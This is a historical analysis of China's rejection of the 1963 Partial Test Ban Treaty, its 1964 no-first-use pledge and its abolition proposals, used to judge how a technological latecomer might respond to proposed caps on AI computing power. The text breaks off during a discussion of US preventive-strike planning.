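# China's 1964 no-first-use pledge and call for total nuclear disarmament, and what they suggest about limits on AI computing power

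## Nuclear leaders and latecomers in 1963, and the terms needed

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. On the same day, its government promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons and proposed a summit of all countries to discuss abolishing them. Beijing had already called for abolition in July 1963, in response to a treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere except underground. It has returned to the subject many times, most recently between 2024 and 2026, when it asked the other nuclear powers for a treaty against the first use of nuclear weapons.

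In 1963 and 1964 China was a latecomer to nuclear weapons, meaning a state that acquires, or is about to acquire, a powerful technology when others already have much more of it. It is in a similar position on artificial intelligence (AI) today, trailing the United States in the computing power that the most capable AI systems depend on. Some people who worry about those systems want governments to agree on a limit to that computing power. Nobody knows how China would respond to such an offer, but its responses to the nuclear limits that other governments proposed while they were far ahead provide some evidence.

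### Who held what

By the middle of 1963, only four countries had exploded a nuclear device, and only three of them had warheads in stock. The United States had by far the largest arsenal. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) lists 28,133 warheads on 30 June 1963, the end of the fiscal year, and 29,463 a year later. Historians rely on estimates for the other countries, and the best-known series is by the nuclear forces analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a reprint of that series by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, lists 4,238 Soviet and 280 British warheads for 1963. France had been testing since 1960 but first appears in the series in 1964, with four warheads.

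The table lists each country's warheads and the number of nuclear explosions it had carried out. The explosion counts come from Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, compiled for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| | Warheads, 1963 | Warheads, 1964 | Explosions to the end of 1962 | Of these, underground | Explosions in 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28,133 | 29,463 | 302 | 89 | 45, all underground |
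| Soviet Union | 4,238 | 5,221 | 221 | 2 | 9, all underground |
| Britain | 280 | 310 | 23 | 2 | 2, both underground |
| France | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3, all underground |
| China | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, in the atmosphere |

The American total of 302 includes the two bombs dropped on Japan in 1945. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* leaves those two out but otherwise gives the same count for each year up to 1962, so the explosion counts are fairly reliable.

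The warhead numbers for countries other than the United States are less certain. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, reported new information that Britain's arsenal had peaked at about 500 in the 1970s, whereas their older series never exceeds 350. Even for the United States, the older series has 29,459 warheads in 1963, about 1,300 more than the official figure, perhaps because the two counts use different dates or treat retired warheads differently. These discrepancies do not change the ranking. The National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) warns that sources on the other countries' forces frequently disagree, but still found it safe to conclude that the United States led the Soviet Union in numbers by six to ten years during the buildup. The older series is consistent with that lead, since its Soviet figure for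 1963 lies between the American figures for 1955 and 1956.

In 1963 China had no warheads and had tested nothing, but it had openly said it intended to build nuclear weapons. *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (1965), an article in *The China Quarterly*, dates the first announcement to May 1958, when Foreign Minister Chen Yi told German correspondents that China would make atomic bombs. China then expected Soviet help under an agreement of 15 October 1957, which obliged Moscow to supply technical data for making the weapons. According to the Chinese government, the Soviet Union cancelled the agreement on 20 June 1959 and refused to provide a sample bomb. China continued alone. In August 1963, when the two governments were trading hostile public statements over the test ban, China was fourteen months from its first nuclear explosion.

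The Republic of China, the rival government on Taiwan, held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. The People's Republic therefore had no vote in the General Assembly and no veto in the Security Council. It also had no part in the talks that produced the test ban.

### What the test ban forbade and what it allowed

The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it took effect on 10 October. The treaty has five articles and fills two pages in NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963). Article I forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty allows underground explosions if their radioactive debris stays inside the borders of the country that sets them off. The negotiators first sought a ban on all tests but gave that up, partly because they could not agree on how to detect underground ones.

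Under the treaty, each party also promised not to cause, encourage or take part in anyone else's forbidden tests, which ruled out helping an ally with one. Any state could join, and any party could leave on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. Amendments needed a majority of all the parties, including all three original parties, so each of the three held a veto. The treaty had no inspection clause. It set no limit on making, storing or using warheads, although the preamble named general and complete disarmament as the signatories' principal aim.

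Every party to the treaty accepted the same duty, but it burdened some much less than others. The United States kept its measurements from about 300 earlier explosions. Of these, 89 had been underground, so its laboratories knew how to continue testing there. Fedchenko's table lists 56 explosions by the three original parties in 1964, the treaty's first full year, all of them underground. Britain conducted two of these at the American site in Nevada. Stockpiles also grew. The United States added 1,330 warheads between the end of fiscal 1963 and the end of fiscal 1964, more than four times as many as Britain possessed.

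A state that had never tested a bomb did not yet know whether its first would work, and the treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, the simplest place to find out. All eight of China's nuclear explosions from 1964 to 1968 were in the atmosphere, and it did not manage an underground test until 1969. If China had signed in 1963 and complied, it would have had to delay its programme or learn to test underground from the start.

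The treaty would have slowed a latecomer's weapons program and made it more expensive, but it probably would not have kept the country from building a bomb. France carried out an underground test in 1961, the year after its first explosion. India, which had joined the treaty, set off its first device underground in 1974 without breaking it, and Pakistan and North Korea later did all their testing underground. The leaders gave something up too. The United States and the Soviet Union together set off 117 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere or under water in 1962, and none in 1964. The Soviet Union gave up more than the United States, because it had tested underground only twice and had to abandon nearly its whole method of testing. Still, France and China, the two countries that were only starting out, stayed outside the treaty and went on to test in the atmosphere, China from 1964 and France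 again from 1966.

A freeze holds every party at its present level and so preserves the gap between them. The test ban was looser than a freeze in its effect on stockpiles, because the leaders could keep building weapons and widen the gap. Its effect on testing was closer to a freeze for a country that had never tested, because it banned the easiest way to start while the leaders kept what they had learned from their own tests.

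Beijing also had a reason to refuse the treaty that was unrelated to nuclear testing. Taiwan's government joined on 23 August 1963. *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* records that a week later the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, argued that signing would have led China into a "two Chinas" trap, in which it would sit beside Taipei as if both were lawful governments. The 1963 refusal is therefore imperfect evidence of how a latecomer weighs a technical limit, because at least two motives favored refusing.

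### Promises about use

The test ban restricted nuclear testing, while China's own proposals have mostly concerned the use and existence of nuclear weapons. The terms for promises about use are easy to confuse.

No first use is a promise to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. A non-use agreement is wider: its parties promise not to use nuclear weapons at all, even in reply. A negative security assurance is a promise not to use or threaten nuclear weapons against states that have none. ("Negative" means that the state giving it undertakes to refrain from something, as opposed to coming to anyone's aid.)

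Suppose that states A and B have nuclear weapons and state C has none. Whether A may use its own weapons then depends on which promise it has made:

| What happens | A has promised no first use | A has joined a non-use agreement | A has given a negative security assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B invades A with tanks | No | No | Yes |
| B attacks A with nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes |
| C invades A with tanks | No | No | No |

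None of these promises removes any warheads, and a government can break any of them within minutes. They most constrain nuclear powers that practise extended deterrence, which means promising to defend allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. By 1963 the United States had made that promise to Western Europe and Japan, partly to deter an attack by a large conventional army. An American pledge of no first use would have withdrawn the nuclear threat against such an attack. China had made no such promise to allies, and with one warhead in 1964 it had very little to gain from using nuclear weapons first.

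The same pledge can thus require one government to give up much more than another, and two more terms help describe this. A counterproposal is an offer made in answer to limits proposed by others, on different terms. An equalizing proposal is one that would remove or shrink the leader's advantage, so that the leader gives up more than the latecomer. Abolition is the plainest example. China's standing phrase for it is "complete prohibition and thorough destruction", and on the figures for 1964 it would have required the United States to give up 29,463 warheads and China one. Calling a proposal equalizing does not imply that it is sincere or insincere, since a government may strongly want abolition and also recognize that its rival would give up most of the weapons.

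Some of the later proposals concern the five nuclear-weapon states, the only countries that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons. They are the United States, Russia (formerly the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China.

### Compute caps, and what to ask of each proposal

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the compute that anyone may own or use, for example in one training run.

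Whether a cap favours the leader depends on where the parties set it. If the leader has ten units of compute and the latecomer has two, a cap that holds each at its present level is a freeze, and it makes the five-to-one advantage permanent. A common ceiling of ten stops the leader and lets the latecomer catch up, if it can get the chips. If export controls (here, the US rules that restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment) keep the latecomer at two, the common ceiling has the same effect as a freeze. A common ceiling of two would be an equalizing proposal, since the leader would give up eight units and the latecomer none. Even then, the leader would keep what it had learned with the larger machines, much as the nuclear powers kept their test results in 1963.

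A cap on AI computing power agreed while one side leads can freeze that lead. The 1963 test ban is a useful comparison because it is well documented and forced a latecomer to decide whether to accept a limit that the leaders had drawn up. The comparison is imperfect because computing power earns money and does ordinary work every day, while warheads do neither. Limiting compute therefore means giving up income and useful work, a loss with no parallel in the nuclear cases.

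The proposals come from different decades and governments, and the same five questions make them comparable.

1. What limit was it answering? A call for abolition means one thing when nobody has asked the proposer for anything, and another when it arrives within days of a smaller request.

2. What would each side give up? The answer can change with the unit. Counted in warheads the test ban cost nobody anything. Counted in methods, it took from the Soviet Union a kind of testing it had used 136 times in 1961 and 1962, and from China one it had not yet used at all.

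3. How would compliance be checked? The test ban could do without inspectors because an explosion in the open air scatters debris that other countries can collect. A promise about use offers nothing to inspect until a war begins, and abolition would require some way of finding the last hidden warhead.

4. Was there a first step that the proposer could take alone? A pledge of no first use needs nobody else's signature. Taking such a step is some evidence that a government means its larger offer, though weak evidence where the step is cheap.

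5. What did the proposer do meanwhile, and what did it later accept? A latecomer that goes on building while it calls for abolition may be playing for time, or it may sincerely hold that it cannot stay unarmed while others are armed. Its conduct at the moment can rarely settle which. Later conduct helps more: China signed a ban on all nuclear tests in September 1996, two months after the last of its 45 explosions.

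## China's answer to the test ban of July 1963

American, Soviet and British negotiators finished the text of the test ban on 25 July 1963. Six days later, before anyone had signed it, the Chinese government issued a statement rejecting the treaty and proposing its own disarmament programme. This is the closest nuclear parallel to a country that is behind in AI responding to a cap on computing power offered by the countries ahead of it.

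Beijing's main charge was that the treaty protected a nuclear monopoly. It argued that by separating the end of testing from the abolition of nuclear weapons, the treaty made it legal for three powers to go on making, storing and using them. A September 1963 report on Taiwan Today quotes the Chinese government as calling it "unthinkable" to join "this dirty fraud".

Premier Zhou Enlai made the argument more concretely to a Kenyan delegation on 5 September. According to the Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963), he said that the big powers no longer needed atmospheric tests because they already had the main data, and that they had kept everything else, including underground tests and the freedom to pass weapons to allies. He was right about what the treaty still allowed, but he understated what Moscow had given up, since the Soviet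 Union had tested underground only twice.

The Soviet government had made much the same objection a year earlier. The CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963) notes that Beijing quoted Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet negotiator, who had argued in Geneva in August 1962 that a partial ban would legalize underground tests and so give the West a military advantage.

### What each side would have given up

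Zhou's *Letter to All Government Heads* (1963) quoted the programme in full. All countries, nuclear or not, would pledge not to use, export, import, manufacture, test or stockpile nuclear weapons. They would destroy their existing weapons and delivery systems, and disband every establishment that researched, tested or made nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers would have lost their arsenals, and China, which had no warheads, would have had to close its weapons programme. Four measures were to be taken as first steps towards total disarmament.

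Under the first measure, countries would dismantle all their military bases on foreign soil, whether or not the bases held nuclear weapons, and bring home any nuclear weapons they kept abroad. The United States would have lost the most, because its promises to defend Western Europe and Japan depended on forces stationed there. The Soviet Union would have had to leave its bases in Eastern Europe. China had no comparable bases to give up and would have been a good deal safer. The Nautilus Institute describes the US Pacific Command's plans for 1963, which included a general war against Soviet and Chinese forces and a defence of South Korea with nuclear strikes.

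The second measure was to create four nuclear-weapon-free zones, in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America, and Asia and the Pacific. The Asia-Pacific zone was to include the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. The Chinese government did not define a zone, but if no one could keep nuclear weapons inside one, the two largest nuclear powers would have had to remove them from their own territory. Since the first measure already required them to bring their weapons back from abroad, they would have had nowhere left on land to put them. The Chinese government called this a first step, but on this reading it would have taken the United States and the Soviet Union most of the way to abolition.

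Unlike earlier versions, the zone would have bound China too. Sinha (1964), in *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, an internal paper of the Indian foreign ministry, traced Chinese calls for such a zone back to 1958 and noted that none of the early ones promised to give up developing atomic weapons in China. The August 1960 version already included the United States, and the July 1963 version added China.

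The third measure, a ban on exporting or importing nuclear weapons and the technical data for making them, would have changed little for China, because Soviet help had ended in 1959. The United States would have had to stop sharing weapons data with Britain and drop its plan for a joint NATO nuclear force. Even so, part of this measure was close to what Western governments wanted. According to a Soviet report recorded in the CIA survey, Lord Home, the British foreign secretary, had just called an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons a logical next step.

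The fourth measure was an end to all nuclear tests, including underground ones. Taken alone, it would have hurt China more than anyone, because it would have ruled out the underground tests that the partial ban still allowed a newcomer to conduct. Washington and London were also most likely to accept this measure, because they had first sought a full ban themselves.

None of the four measures provided for inspection. Beijing probably could not have expected other governments to trust an unverified promise not to build the bomb while it was visibly building one. A press report of 24 July, preserved by Papers Past, cited diplomats who said that China intended to press ahead with its own weapons, and on 26 July the prominent Chinese official Guo Moruo declared that someone would soon break the nuclear monopoly. Radio Prague pointed out the discrepancy within days. The clauses that bound China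 would not constrain it as long as the other powers refused theirs, and Beijing had good reason to expect that they would.

### Zhou's letter and the replies

On 2 August Zhou sent the programme to the world's heads of government and asked for a "positive response" to the idea of a summit. Washington had already dismissed the proposal as "sweeping and unrealistic", and the *People's Daily* attacked that reply the same day.

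China and the United States had no diplomatic relations, so their ambassadors in Poland, Wang Bingnan and John Cabot, handled the matter. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) describes a meeting on 7 August at which Wang handed over a draft joint announcement. Under the draft, the two governments would jointly propose the Asian and Pacific zone, and the United States would withdraw all its military bases and nuclear weapons from the areas around China. The draft was much shorter than the July programme and more one-sided, because it kept the withdrawal of American bases but left out the full test ban, the measure that would have restricted China most.

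Cabot answered that the United States also sought general disarmament but that this was impossible without verification. Wang pressed for an early reply, and they agreed to meet again on 11 September. Wang evidently never got the agreement he wanted. In April 1964 he was still listing a draft on "lifting nuclear threat from China" among his side's past efforts, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1964).

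In private, American officials treated the zones as a nuisance. The State Department's *Highlights From Secretary of State Rusk's Policy Planning Meeting* records that in an October 1963 discussion someone suggested trying to "divert" Beijing from nuclear-free zones and other regional schemes. The planners thought China's neighbours could not cut their forces without endangering their internal security. They also agreed to keep China out of the Geneva disarmament talks for the immediate future, although they recognised that it would have to take part in the later stages of disarmament.

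China's friends were warmer, though to varying degrees. North Vietnam's premier backed the summit on 19 August (Pham, 1963, *Letter to Chou En-lai*). Pakistan's ambassador reported that his government was still considering the summit and was preparing to sign the test ban, according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963), dated 12 August. Chen, who was also foreign minister, hoped Pakistan would not sign, and asked it to attach conditions if it had to. The summit never met. A foreign newspaper, in a comment reprinted by Taiwan Today, called it naive to expect world leaders to outlaw a weapon when its three owners had needed years just to agree on limiting tests.

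### The quarrel with Moscow

The sharpest replies came from the Soviet Union, which was still formally China's ally. Between 31 July and 21 September, each government published three long statements against the other.

China opened by accusing the Soviet leaders of betraying their own people and the socialist countries. On 3 August Moscow called the accusation "impudent" and dismissed the summit proposal as propaganda. It said that only people who did not want to disarm would hide behind "flashy phrases about the most radical disarmament measures". Its explanation for its own change of mind since 1962 was weaker. It said that science was moving fast and that "what was unacceptable only yesterday might prove most useful today". It added that Soviet nuclear weapons already protected China.

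Beijing rejected that protection on 15 August. In the same statement, which *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* quotes, it accused Moscow of tearing up the 1957 agreement on nuclear help and withholding the technical data. Sinha added that the breakdown was partly due to the Soviet Union's talks with the United States on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If so, arms control between the two leading nuclear powers had already helped end China's foreign help four years before the test ban. Sinha also wrote that, while Moscow was considering the treaty, China sent a series of memoranda warning that the Soviet Union had no right to promise on China's behalf that it would not make nuclear weapons.

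Moscow replied on 21 August that China could not afford the bomb. Moscow argued that two or three weapons would exhaust China's economy without solving its problem, according to NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*. In the Soviet summary of its 1 September answer, China said it was ready to work for a hundred years, if necessary, to make its own weapons.

The last round, the Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963), contains the fullest Soviet case. Its main points were these:

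- If Moscow armed its allies, Washington would have an excuse to arm West Germany and Japan, and the danger of war would grow.
- Mao himself had said in September 1958 that China need not make such costly weapons, given Soviet progress.
- The treaty imposed identical obligations on everyone and gave the United States no one-sided advantage.
- Beijing had copied its July programme from earlier Soviet proposals that it had recently called "illusions", and was using it to obstruct the test ban.
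- On 1 September Beijing had already retreated from that programme to a mere ban on using nuclear weapons, like the ban on poison gas.

The first point is a serious argument against spreading nuclear weapons, though it gave China no reason to stop building its own. The third is true of the treaty's wording, but it contradicts Kuznetsov's 1962 argument about a one-sided advantage. The accusation of a retreat is harder to judge, because a government can press for a ban on use without dropping its larger demand. Still, China did move in that direction. The first step in its 1964 summit proposal, described in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, was also an agreement about use.

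### Was the offer meant?

Beijing may have decided to refuse the treaty and then presented its refusal as an offer. The timing fits, since China was nearly alone in opposing a popular agreement, and CIA analysts took its call for a summit as a sign that it was worried about its isolation. Sinha similarly concluded that the disarmament programme was meant to defeat the test ban and to justify a Chinese bomb once the others had refused a complete ban. The CIA, Moscow and New Delhi were all hostile to China (India had fought a border war with it the year before), so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

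Chinese leaders' own words are stronger evidence. On 14 June 1963, before the treaty existed, the Chinese Communist Party wrote to its Soviet counterpart that proposals for general disarmament were necessary "in order to expose and combat the imperialists' arms expansion". In October, according to Sinha, Chen told Japanese journalists that China wanted nuclear weapons not only for defence but also because "they are a mark of a first-class power". Someone who held that view would find it hard to accept a programme that closed China's laboratories.

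The other reading is that China meant what it said and expected nothing better from the leaders. Its calls for a nuclear-free zone went back five years, and in private Chen told the Pakistani ambassador much what Beijing was saying in public, that the treaty was "targeted against us" and that the real task was to end underground tests and abolish the weapons. (He was courting Pakistan, so this is modest evidence.)

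The suspicion behind those remarks was also better founded than Washington admitted. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reported in August that the State Department had called it a propaganda attempt to accuse the United States and the Soviet Union of working together against a Chinese bomb. Yet participants in the October planning meeting described preventing that bomb as a goal the United States shared with Moscow, and suggested that the test ban might have been part of a Soviet campaign to achieve it. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes an earlier White House meeting on the test ban talks, held on 21 June 1963. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary about the idea of an "accidental drop" on China's nuclear sites, in a passage that the State Department's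 published record omits.

Beijing's refusal to join the treaty in July had less to do with Taiwan than it might appear. Taipei did not join until 23 August, more than three weeks after Beijing refused, and Moscow maintained that it had already told Washington it would not recognise Taipei's signature. Beijing may have expected Taipei to sign, but its statements at the time focused on the nuclear monopoly and on China's right to make nuclear weapons.

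Both readings can be partly true. In the same June letter, the Chinese party wrote that pressure might compel the imperialists to accept "some kind of agreement on disarmament", so it saw such proposals both as a way to embarrass its opponents and as something that might one day work. On balance, Beijing's objection to the treaty looks sincere, but it seems not to have expected to have to carry out its counterproposal.

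China's later conduct on the fourth measure supports this. In November 1964, a month after China's first nuclear test, the *People's Daily* made clear that China would not join even a treaty that also banned underground tests. China signed such a treaty only in 1996, after it had finished testing.

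## The statement of 16 October 1964

China had no nuclear weapons when it called for their abolition in July 1963. It repeated the call less than fifteen months later, on the day it exploded its first device. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), about a thousand words long in English, contains a unilateral promise never to use nuclear weapons first and a separate proposal to other governments that is easy to confuse with that promise.

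### The argument in order

The government began by saying that China was "forced to conduct nuclear tests" by a growing American nuclear threat. It said China would not have needed the weapons if its earlier calls for abolition had succeeded.

This claim had some basis. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000), a study of declassified American documents, dates the full programme to January 1955, when Mao Zedong authorised it during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. A second crisis in 1958 and the arrival of American nuclear weapons on Taiwan made him surer of the decision. But he also believed that even a few weapons would raise China's standing in the world, a motive the government left out of its statement.

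The government then repeated its charge that the test ban treaty was a fraud meant to protect a nuclear monopoly, now citing a year of evidence. It said the United States had continued making warheads and had carried out "several dozen" underground tests. That was accurate, since the American total for 1964 alone was 45. Other complaints were less accurate, such as the accusation that Washington was already putting nuclear weapons into West German hands through the joint NATO nuclear force, which was still only a plan.

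The government then repeated Mao's saying that the atom bomb is a paper tiger. It said China's aim in building the bomb was "to break the nuclear monopoly of the nuclear powers and to eliminate nuclear weapons", and added that people, not weapons, decide wars.

China then promised that it would not be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and ...". The promise was unconditional. It did not depend on how anyone else replied, and it made no exception for an invasion of China.

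The government then told the "revolutionary peoples of the world" that the Chinese bomb should encourage them, and assured everyone else that China would not commit "the error of adventurism". It said it understood why many countries wanted all nuclear tests to stop, but argued that the monopoly on nuclear weapons was making nuclear war more likely.

The Chinese government explained how building nuclear weapons would help to abolish them. It said that countries with nuclear weapons are "haughty" towards those without them, but that once their opponents have them too, nuclear threats become less effective and abolition becomes more likely. This is presumably because countries are more willing to give up weapons that are less useful for making threats.

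Recent history did not support this. The Soviet Union had ended the American monopoly in 1949, and by 1964 the two countries together had nearly 35,000 warheads. The same reasoning would also justify a bomb for any country with a nuclear-armed enemy, and each new nuclear power is one more government that has to agree to abolition. Still, the first half of the argument had an unexpected supporter in the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. According to Burr and Richelson, he told an American envoy in July 1963 that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", because whoever lacked the weapons shouted the loudest.

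The Chinese government then proposed a summit of all the countries of the world to discuss the complete prohibition and thorough destruction of nuclear weapons, with an agreement not to use them as the first step. It argued that if governments with huge stockpiles would not even promise not to use them, other countries had no reason to trust them or go without defences. China would continue to strengthen its own defences until nuclear weapons were abolished. Zhou Enlai sent the proposal to the world's heads of government the next day.

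Beijing had months to prepare the statement. Early in 1964 the CIA reported that Chinese officials expected the first test that year, and one agent reported that Zhou had told Mali's leader, Modibo Keita, to expect it in October. The central proposal, a ban on the use of nuclear weapons, had already appeared in Beijing's statement of 1 September 1963, more than a year before the test and at the height of its quarrel with Moscow.

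### The pledge and the first step

China's no-first-use pledge still allows it to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. The non-use agreement it proposed for the summit was wider. The nuclear powers, and any countries that might soon join them, would "undertake not to use nuclear weapons" against non-nuclear countries, nuclear-free zones or each other. That list covers every country, and China made no exception for retaliation.

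In practice the difference might have been smaller. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had joined the 1925 ban on poison gas on the understanding that they could retaliate with gas, and governments might have attached the same condition to a nuclear agreement. Beijing did not say whether it would have accepted such a condition.

A country that has promised only no first use can still keep an arsenal to deter a nuclear attack. An agreement never to use nuclear weapons comes closer to abolition, because it leaves the countries that sign it no declared reason to keep any.

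It was also an equalizing proposal. The United States would have lost its nuclear guarantee to its allies and its right to retaliate with the world's largest arsenal, while China would have lost a right to retaliate that it could not yet exercise.

Readers can easily miss this, partly because some never see the proposal. The Internet Modern History Sourcebook, a collection for introductory history classes, carries an abridged text from a pamphlet the Chinese government published in 1965. The abridgement includes the pledge but omits the proposed summit and the first step.

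The proposal was much shorter than the programme of July 1963. It dropped all four of the earlier preliminary measures: closing foreign bases, creating nuclear-weapon-free zones, banning the export and import of nuclear weapons, and ending all testing. It mentioned the zones only as places that nuclear powers would promise not to attack. The 1963 programme had included this idea, which the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarises as a "corresponding obligation" towards each zone.

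China's own test that afternoon explains why the proposal left out testing. Dropping the base closures made the request much less one-sided, since the United States could have accepted the new first step without withdrawing any troops. The omission of the ban on transfers is harder to explain. American officials believed that China had hinted to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that it might share nuclear technology. That could explain the omission, but the evidence is weak because it is an adversary's report of a hint.

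The statement also added a unilateral promise, which the government's 1963 proposals had not contained. The government now put an agreement not to use nuclear weapons ahead of every other measure, and it extended that agreement to countries close to having the bomb. It named none, but India was an obvious candidate. A Pentagon official estimated that September that India could probably produce a nuclear weapon within a year.

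On 3 November, Zhou explained the choice of first step to Douglas Jay, the trade minister in Britain's new Labour government. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Zhou Enlai's Discussion with British Minister President of the Board* (1964), he argued that the nuclear powers would give up their weapons only after accepting limits on their use, and would accept those limits only if countries without nuclear weapons were present to press them. He therefore wanted every country at the summit.

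Jay suggested starting with a smaller meeting. Zhou answered that a few countries had been discussing disarmament in Geneva for years without result, passing the subject back and forth with the UN General Assembly. He acknowledged that small conferences had worked for Indochina and Laos, but said those were local questions. He also wanted the summit to meet outside the United Nations, because the People's Republic had no seat there and some other countries would be excluded even if it gained one.

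The argument was coherent, and it also suited China. China would have been the weakest of five at a small meeting of nuclear powers, whereas most of those at a summit of all countries would have had no nuclear weapons to give up. The record needs some caution because it contains only Zhou's side of the conversation, and the Wilson Center Digital Archive translated it from a Chinese journal of party documents that published it in 1994. It is good evidence of the argument Beijing wanted the British to hear.

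Zhou also got some facts wrong. He told Jay that the United States had carried out almost 400 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The true number was little more than half that. Of the 302 American explosions up to the end of 1962, only 213 took place above ground or under water.

Beijing did not mention inspection in 1964, just as it had not in 1963. The first step could have worked without inspection, but abolition required it. The government did not explain how the world would get from the first step to abolition, and it gave no timetable or order in which countries would disarm. The silence on inspection was hardly an oversight, since the American ambassador in Warsaw had raised the lack of verification more than a year earlier.

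### One device against 35,000 warheads

In 1964 the four other nuclear-armed countries held about 35,000 warheads. China had exploded its only known device, though it is estimated to have had one warhead by December. If every government had agreed to abolition on 16 October, the United States would have had to destroy about 84 percent of the warheads, the Soviet Union most of the rest, and China, by that estimate, no more than one.

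Abolition would have required China to close an industry that had only just begun to produce, a loss that a count of warheads leaves out. Burr and Richelson report that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou made its first satisfactory weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, and that the complex at Jiuquan made the first nuclear components for a bomb in April. Nearly ten years of work, much of it without Soviet help, had gone into those plants. Still, China would have lost much less than the United States and the Soviet Union.

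On 16 October China had no nuclear weapon that it could deliver. It exploded its test device on a tower about 340 feet high in the desert at Lop Nur. Two weeks earlier, a State Department spokesman had correctly told reporters that China was a "long way" from having delivery systems, but China developed them quickly. An aircraft first dropped a Chinese nuclear bomb on 14 May 1965, and a missile first carried a live Chinese warhead on 27 October 1966. China exploded its first full hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967.

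### Why Beijing made the pledge

One explanation for the pledge is that China gave up very little by making it. China could not yet launch a nuclear attack, and striking first once it could would have been suicidal. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner who spent 1963 studying what a Chinese bomb would mean, had already reached a similar conclusion. Because American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach America, he thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that China would use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under serious attack.

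Weak nuclear powers sometimes want the option of first use as a last resort against an invasion they could not otherwise stop. France had four warheads in 1964 and made no pledge of no first use. China could more easily give up the option because it had an enormous army. Officials at a planning meeting in September 1964 observed that it already had "overwhelming conventional superiority" over its neighbours, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China*.

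China gave up little by making the pledge, which helps explain why Beijing was able to make it, but not why it wanted to or why the pledge lasted. If this had been the only reason, Beijing would be expected to withdraw the pledge as its arsenal grew, but it was still repeating it sixty years later.

Chinese leaders' beliefs about nuclear weapons better explain this persistence. If Mao thought that a bomb could not win a war but could protect China from threats, he needed only enough weapons to strike back, and using them first would have gained him nothing. For more than thirty years after 1964, China did not build the forces it needed to end its vulnerability to an American or Soviet first strike. In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, the political scientists Fravel and Medeiros (2010) find this puzzling and argue that beliefs like these among senior leaders were one of two reasons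 for it.

In 1964 either poverty or its leaders' beliefs about nuclear weapons would have led China to a small force and a modest promise, so evidence from that year cannot show which was the reason. After the early 1980s China had the money and expertise to build much more. According to Fravel and Medeiros, it still aimed for what they call assured retaliation, meaning the fewest weapons that could credibly threaten to hit back after an attack. That favours belief over poverty as the explanation for the later decades. It is weaker evidence about the 1964 decision, because leaders can grow attached to a policy they first adopted for lack of a better option.

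Beijing may also have wanted to reassure governments in Asia and Africa. The United States expected a Chinese bomb to frighten them, and in September 1962 Secretary of State Dean Rusk approved a campaign to calm Asian opinion in advance. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes how the CIA was to write articles that foreign newspapers would print without naming their source. State Department analysts predicted that China would use its bomb mainly as a political weapon, to win respect and encourage other countries to stay neutral. Much of the statement fits that prediction, including the invitation to every country and the line "The Chinese people can be trusted".

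But China could have reassured nearly every government in Asia and Africa with a negative security assurance, a narrower promise never to use nuclear weapons against countries without them. Its actual pledge also ruled out striking the United States or the Soviet Union first. Reassurance cannot explain that, and one possible explanation is that Beijing feared those two countries might attack its nuclear plants.

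### American plans for a preventive strike

The fear was reasonable. The documents that Burr and Richelson assembled contradict McGeorge Bundy, who was national security adviser to Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson and claimed in 1988 that the White House discussions had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent".

In January 1963 Bundy told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act. On 22 January Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the test ban talks was "to halt or delay the development of an atomic capability" by China. Beijing's complaint that the treaty was aimed at China was therefore much better founded than its other charges.

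The Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in April on how the United States might force China to accept a test ban. The options ranged from propaganda, sabotage and blockade to bombing the nuclear plants, and included using a single tactical nuclear weapon. The Chiefs were not enthusiastic, and their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force "unrealistic" because China might sign under pressure and then cheat. He thought military action would work better if the Soviet Union took part or at least approved.

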